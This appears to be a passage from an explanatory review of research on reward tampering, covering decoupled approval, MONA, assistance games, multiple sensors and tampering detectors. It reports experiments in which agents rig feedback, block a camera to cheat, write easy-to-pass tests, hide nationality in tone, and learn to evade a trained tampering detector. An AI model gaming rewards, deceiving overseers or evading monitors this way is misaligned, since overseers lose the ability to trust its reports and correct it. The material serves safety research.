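For example, suppose a robot can either clear a dish or press a button. Its owner scores clearing the dish at 1 and pressing the button at 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to whatever score the robot then receives. In ordinary training, the robot receives 1 for the dish and 10 for the button, so it learns to press the button. Now suppose the robot asks its owner to score one action while it takes another, and it presses the button in a fraction q of steps.

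| Action the robot asks about | Owner's score | Average score received |
|---|---|---|
| Clear a dish | 1 | 1 + 10q |
| Press the button | 0 | 10q |

The dish's score is always higher by 1. Pressing the button raises both scores equally, so the increase no longer makes pressing the button look better. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average training step is the same as it would be with uncorrupted scores, as long as tampering adds the same amount to the score of every action the agent might ask about.

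They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Its feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent saw ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
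| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward it can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

A policy gradient method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The last agent in the table had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate presumably comes from bumping into them. The best decoupled agent tampered no more often than that.

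Most of the improvement came from changes other than decoupling. Among the agents based on Q-learning, tampering fell from 78% to 26% when approval replaced reward and the agent stopped planning ahead, and decoupling then reduced it to 12%. The agents that learned from approval without decoupling didn't look for the blocks, but they did throw blocks they came across on the way to an apple.

The approval in this experiment came from a network trained with access to the true rewards, so it was much better than a person's approval is likely to be. People may also find it hard to judge an action that nobody carries out, because they have to imagine its results.

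Some tampering raises only the reward for that same tampering. Suppose the button adds 10 only when the robot asks about pressing the button. If the robot presses it with probability q, asking about it earns 10q on average, compared with 1 for the dish, so training favours the button once the robot presses it more than 10% of the time. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing. Another example is a robot persuading its owner that persuasion is good. They suspect that the method can still work while such actions remain rare.

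### Short horizons and a far-sighted overseer

The apple experiment suggests that an agent is less dangerous if it can't gain from later rewards. But an agent that cares only about the next reward would never walk across a room to reach a dish. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, combines a short horizon with an overseer who looks ahead.

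Ordinary agent: choose a to maximise r(s, a) + expected future rewards

MONA agent: choose a to maximise r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Picking up an empty tray earns no immediate reward, but the overseer can reward it because she sees what the tray is for.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, which requires at least two steps, none of them enough alone. One of the three experiments uses a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The game ends when the camera detects a box going into the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can get both boxes in. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so if honest play takes 6 steps and the trick takes 15, the rewards are 0.94 and 1.85. An ordinary agent learns the trick. A MONA agent loses 0.01 by blocking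 the camera and gets no approval for it, because the overseer, who doesn't need to know that the trick exists, sees no use in that step.

The other experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. The tests earned reward for being correct but not for being thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass, and its programs got high rewards but did badly on a separate set of tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

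In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It wrote that a Welsh teacher had "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but when they changed only her nationality, to English, it warned that she had very little disposable income. Changing an applicant's nationality made the ordinarily trained model's decisions much worse but didn't affect the MONA model's.

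The monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't cause the model to hide them. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded such mentions instead of penalising them, and the model still hid the nationality in its tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy, and the hidden use of nationality returned.

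This is awkward for Silver and Sutton, who want rewards to come from results because human prejudgement limits what an agent can discover. MONA relies on prejudgement for that same reason. If an agent can't learn plans that its overseer doesn't understand, it also can't learn harmful plans that she would miss. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit. They say that it would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA a move like the one AlphaGo played in a 2016 game of Go, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend the method for today's systems.

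Byrnes's views suggest a stronger objection to MONA. In *Reward Function Design*, he says there are very good reasons to expect powerful future AI to act on preferences about the distant future, and he criticises people who think we can build one that never does. A company that wants an agent to found and run a business will want it to plan further ahead than its overseer can. MONA allows long plans only if someone recognises that each step is useful.

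MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. The programming model could still write a program that returned the expected answer to each test, and a chatbot could still flatter its user. An agent can gain by fooling the overseer about its current action. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, which may be difficult if one message from a very capable agent can do serious harm.

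### What happens when the overseer is a trained model?

The grid experiment used ideal approval, which the researchers calculated from a policy that already behaved well. Adding noise made the agent worse at the task, though a somewhat longer horizon could offset this without bringing back the trick. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the ideal overseer with two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to the trick. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

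| Agent in the grid | Used the trick | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best trained overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original researchers released, so they aren't an independent replication. The last row comes mainly from single short runs. Heath trained his agents for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that rarely completes the task has little chance to cheat at it, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath acknowledges this and adds that longer training could produce either a competent agent or renewed cheating.

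### Treating reward as evidence

MONA still gives the agent a number to maximise. An alternative is to have the agent aim to do what its owner wants, and treat rewards, instructions and complaints as clues to what that is. In inverse reward design, the agent treats the reward function that a designer wrote as evidence about the one she meant. In an assistance game, only the person knows what she wants, and the agent learns it from what she does.

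An agent of this kind can't change what it is trying to maximise, because the user's wishes are a fact about her. Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions like those for planning with the present reward function, its only possible reason to interfere with her feedback is to make the feedback more informative. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, it would go straight to the user to ask which she wanted. This is better than merely not avoiding her, but it isn't always welcome, since an agent seeking information might interrogate its user by force.

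The agent also needs a rule for interpreting the clues. In assistance games, the rule is often that people usually choose actions that serve their goals. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that its owner likes how it arranges the dishes, and assumes that people say what they think 95% of the time. If she says "wonderful", its estimate rises to 95%. If she says it because the robot has threatened her, the right estimate is still 50%, since she would have said it whether or not she liked the arrangement. But a rule that only covers what people say freely gives 95% in both cases. As with the chess program's rigged sensor, the designer has to supply a better rule, because the robot can't learn one from experience.

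Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that approximate solutions to assistance games fail much as ordinary reward-seeking does. Just as the robot couldn't tell whether its reward depended on the table or the image, it can't tell its owner's pleasure from the microphone's recording of the word "wonderful", and it may come to pursue the recording. A designer could prevent this through the rule for interpreting clues, but only by correctly describing every way the robot might produce the word without the pleasure.

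Uesato and colleagues point out that methods such as inverse reward design need accurate estimates of the agent's uncertainty, which are hard to get from neural networks. If the robot is wrongly certain that it knows what its owner meant, it has no reason to protect her ability to correct it.

One variant avoids having to interpret tampered feedback. The robot estimates the reward function its owner would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as waiting in its dock. Bullying the real owner doesn't change what she would have given it in that case. However, the robot might ignore a real correction that she wouldn't have made in the imagined case. If it floods the kitchen and she tells it to stop, it may ignore her because she wouldn't have given that order if it had stayed in the dock.

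### Forbidding actions that make two predictions disagree

Everitt and Hutter restrict the actions of an agent that learns its values from reward. Before it acts, the agent predicts both the reward it will see in each state it might reach and the reward its judge would give there, based on the agent's current beliefs about the judge's values. It may take the action only if the two predictions agree.

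Take their chess program, which is 99% sure that its judge likes wins. If it rigs the sensor and loses, it expects to see a reward of 1 for certain, but it believes that there is only a 1% chance that the judge would give 1 for a loss. The predictions disagree, so the program may not rig the sensor. For honest play, both predictions give a 99% chance of a reward of 1 after a win. Everitt and Hutter prove that, for the actions that remain, the value of an action a reduces to

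V(a) = Σ_s B(s | a) Σ_u C(u) u(s)

where B(s | a) is the probability of reaching state s and C(u) is the program's present confidence in each candidate for the judge's values. The observed reward has dropped out of the formula. With a 70% chance of winning, honest play is worth 0.7 × 0.98 − 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.39.

One advantage is that the designer doesn't have to list the ways of rigging a sensor. But the two predictions have to match exactly, which is hard for a program that learns from experience. If an unreliable sensor leads the program to expect a 1 after only 97% of wins, the rule forbids honest play too. Allowing a gap of five percentage points would fix this, but it would also let a program rig its sensor once it was 96% sure that the judge cared about the sensor's reading. Everitt and Hutter say that nobody yet has a robust way to choose starting beliefs that make the two predictions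 consistent.

### More sensors and tampering detectors

Engineers can also make false readings harder to produce. Suppose the table-clearing robot has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.8 a step by honest work. It could instead spend 10 unpaid steps fooling each sensor and then earn 1 a step. With N steps left and m sensors to fool, cheating pays when

N − 10m > 0.8N, or N > 50m

With one camera, the robot gains by cheating if it has more than 50 steps left. If the reward is the lowest reading from a camera, scales and a counter in the dishwasher, the robot must fool all three, and it gains only if it has more than 150 steps left. Using the middle reading instead would let the system tolerate one broken sensor, but the robot would need to fool only two. Extra sensors therefore deter agents with short tasks or few skills, but an agent with many steps left can still gain by cheating. Extra sensors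 also don't help if the agent can defeat them all at once, for example by changing the program that combines their readings.

Another approach is to train a detector to recognise tampering, then penalise the agent for it. In their apple world, Uesato and colleagues trained a network on examples of tampering and honest behaviour. They subtracted reward according to the network's estimated probability of tampering and ended the episode when that probability passed 50%. The network caught every episode of tampering by a separate agent that had learned to tamper without a detector.

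The detector failed when an agent trained against it. The agent learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each a little at a time, instead of moving one block into position. It tampered in 84% of episodes, slightly more than the agent with no detector, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector. Visual success detectors fail in a similar way when robots optimise against them.

Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics. A company can avoid some of this problem by using its detector only to decide whether to release a finished agent, so that the detector gives the agent no training signal. But if the company retrains after each failure until a version passes, it still selects for evasion, though more slowly. Uesato and colleagues think detectors work best with a method such as decoupled approval, which doesn't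 reward the tampering that the detector misses.

### Should a reward depend on what an agent thinks?

Byrnes thinks researchers have neglected the question of what a good reward function would look like. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025), he notes that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on choosing the reward and the rest on maximising it. He says neuroscientists interested in AI similarly study how the brain learns from reward and pay little attention to the hypothalamus and brainstem, which mostly determine what is rewarding.

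He uses lying as an example. A designer may intend to penalize lying, but the program can apply the penalty only when it detects a lie, so the agent is penalized only for getting caught. Suppose a lie gains the agent 2, getting caught costs it 10, and the owner catches 10% of lies. Each lie then earns 1 on average. If the agent gets better at avoiding detection and the owner catches only 1%, each lie earns 1.9 on average, and training encourages the agent to lie more.

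*Reward Function Design*, the companion post, calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. Byrnes argues that nearly all rewards in the literature are behaviorist and that all of these would eventually produce agents that scheme in secret. Curiosity is an exception, because it depends on what the agent's model can predict. He thinks human social drives are another. On his account, the brain partly reads its own thoughts and uses the result as an input to its reward, so a person can feel bad about a lie that nobody will discover.

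Byrnes's example of a spider shows how this could work. Evolution could build a brain that responds directly to the sight of a big spider, but not to a spider nearby but out of view. If the bad feeling came only from seeing the spider, a person could learn to feel better by closing her eyes, much as the robot learns to cover its lens. He proposes that a learned predictor sits between the senses and the reward. It responds to the thought of the spider as well as the sight of it, so closing her eyes doesn't help.

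This is somewhat like rewarding an agent's beliefs, and it faces the same difficulty of reading them correctly. An agent trained against an imperfect reader might learn to think in ways that the reader misses, as the apple-collecting agent learned to move its blocks past the detector. A designer would also have to stop the agent from earning reward by daydreaming. Byrnes says that people get a faint reward from imagining their friends' approval, perhaps 10,000 times a day. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each dish it clears, which takes 20 seconds, and 0.01 each time it imagines a pleased owner. If it can imagine her ten times a second, it earns twice as much by daydreaming as by clearing dishes.

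He also suggests stopping training of the agent's value function before it fits every error in the reward. He expects stopping at a fixed time to be too crude, and warns that an agent whose desires stop developing may apply them badly in unfamiliar situations.

Byrnes doesn't claim to have a solution. He is hopeful because he takes human compassion as evidence that a suitable reward function can exist, though he adds that the human reward function leads to compassion only some of the time. He has hypotheses about how it does so, but says they need much more experimental data. A commenter on the post doubted that a very capable agent could safely maximise any single number, however cleverly designed, and saw the reward as one part of a design that also includes earlier training, outside constraints and tools for inspecting the agent. This seems true of the designs above, since even the most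 successful of them depended on accurate approval from somewhere else.

The table sets each design against the three jobs in producing a reward: choosing what counts as good, sensing what happened, and judging whether it was good.

| Design | Job it protects from the agent | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with the present reward function | Verdict | The function may be wrong, and the agent can still fake its input |
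| Rewarding beliefs | Sensing | The reward function misreads the beliefs, or the agent never learns the truth |
| Decoupled approval | Verdict, if tampering raises all scores equally | Actions that raise only their own score, and mistaken approval |
| MONA | Sensing and verdict at later steps | Single-step hacks, and good plans that the overseer doesn't understand |
| Inverse reward design and assistance games | Choice of what counts as good | Forced or forged evidence that the agent misinterprets |
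| Everitt and Hutter's matching predictions | Sensing | Wrong starting beliefs, or a rule so strict that it forbids honest work |
| Several independent sensors | Sensing, until the agent can fool enough of them | A shared weak point, such as the program that combines them |
| Tampering detector used in training | Sensing, only against tricks it recognises | The agent learns new tricks |
| Rewards that depend on thoughts | None demonstrated so far | Thoughts the reader misses, and reward from daydreaming |
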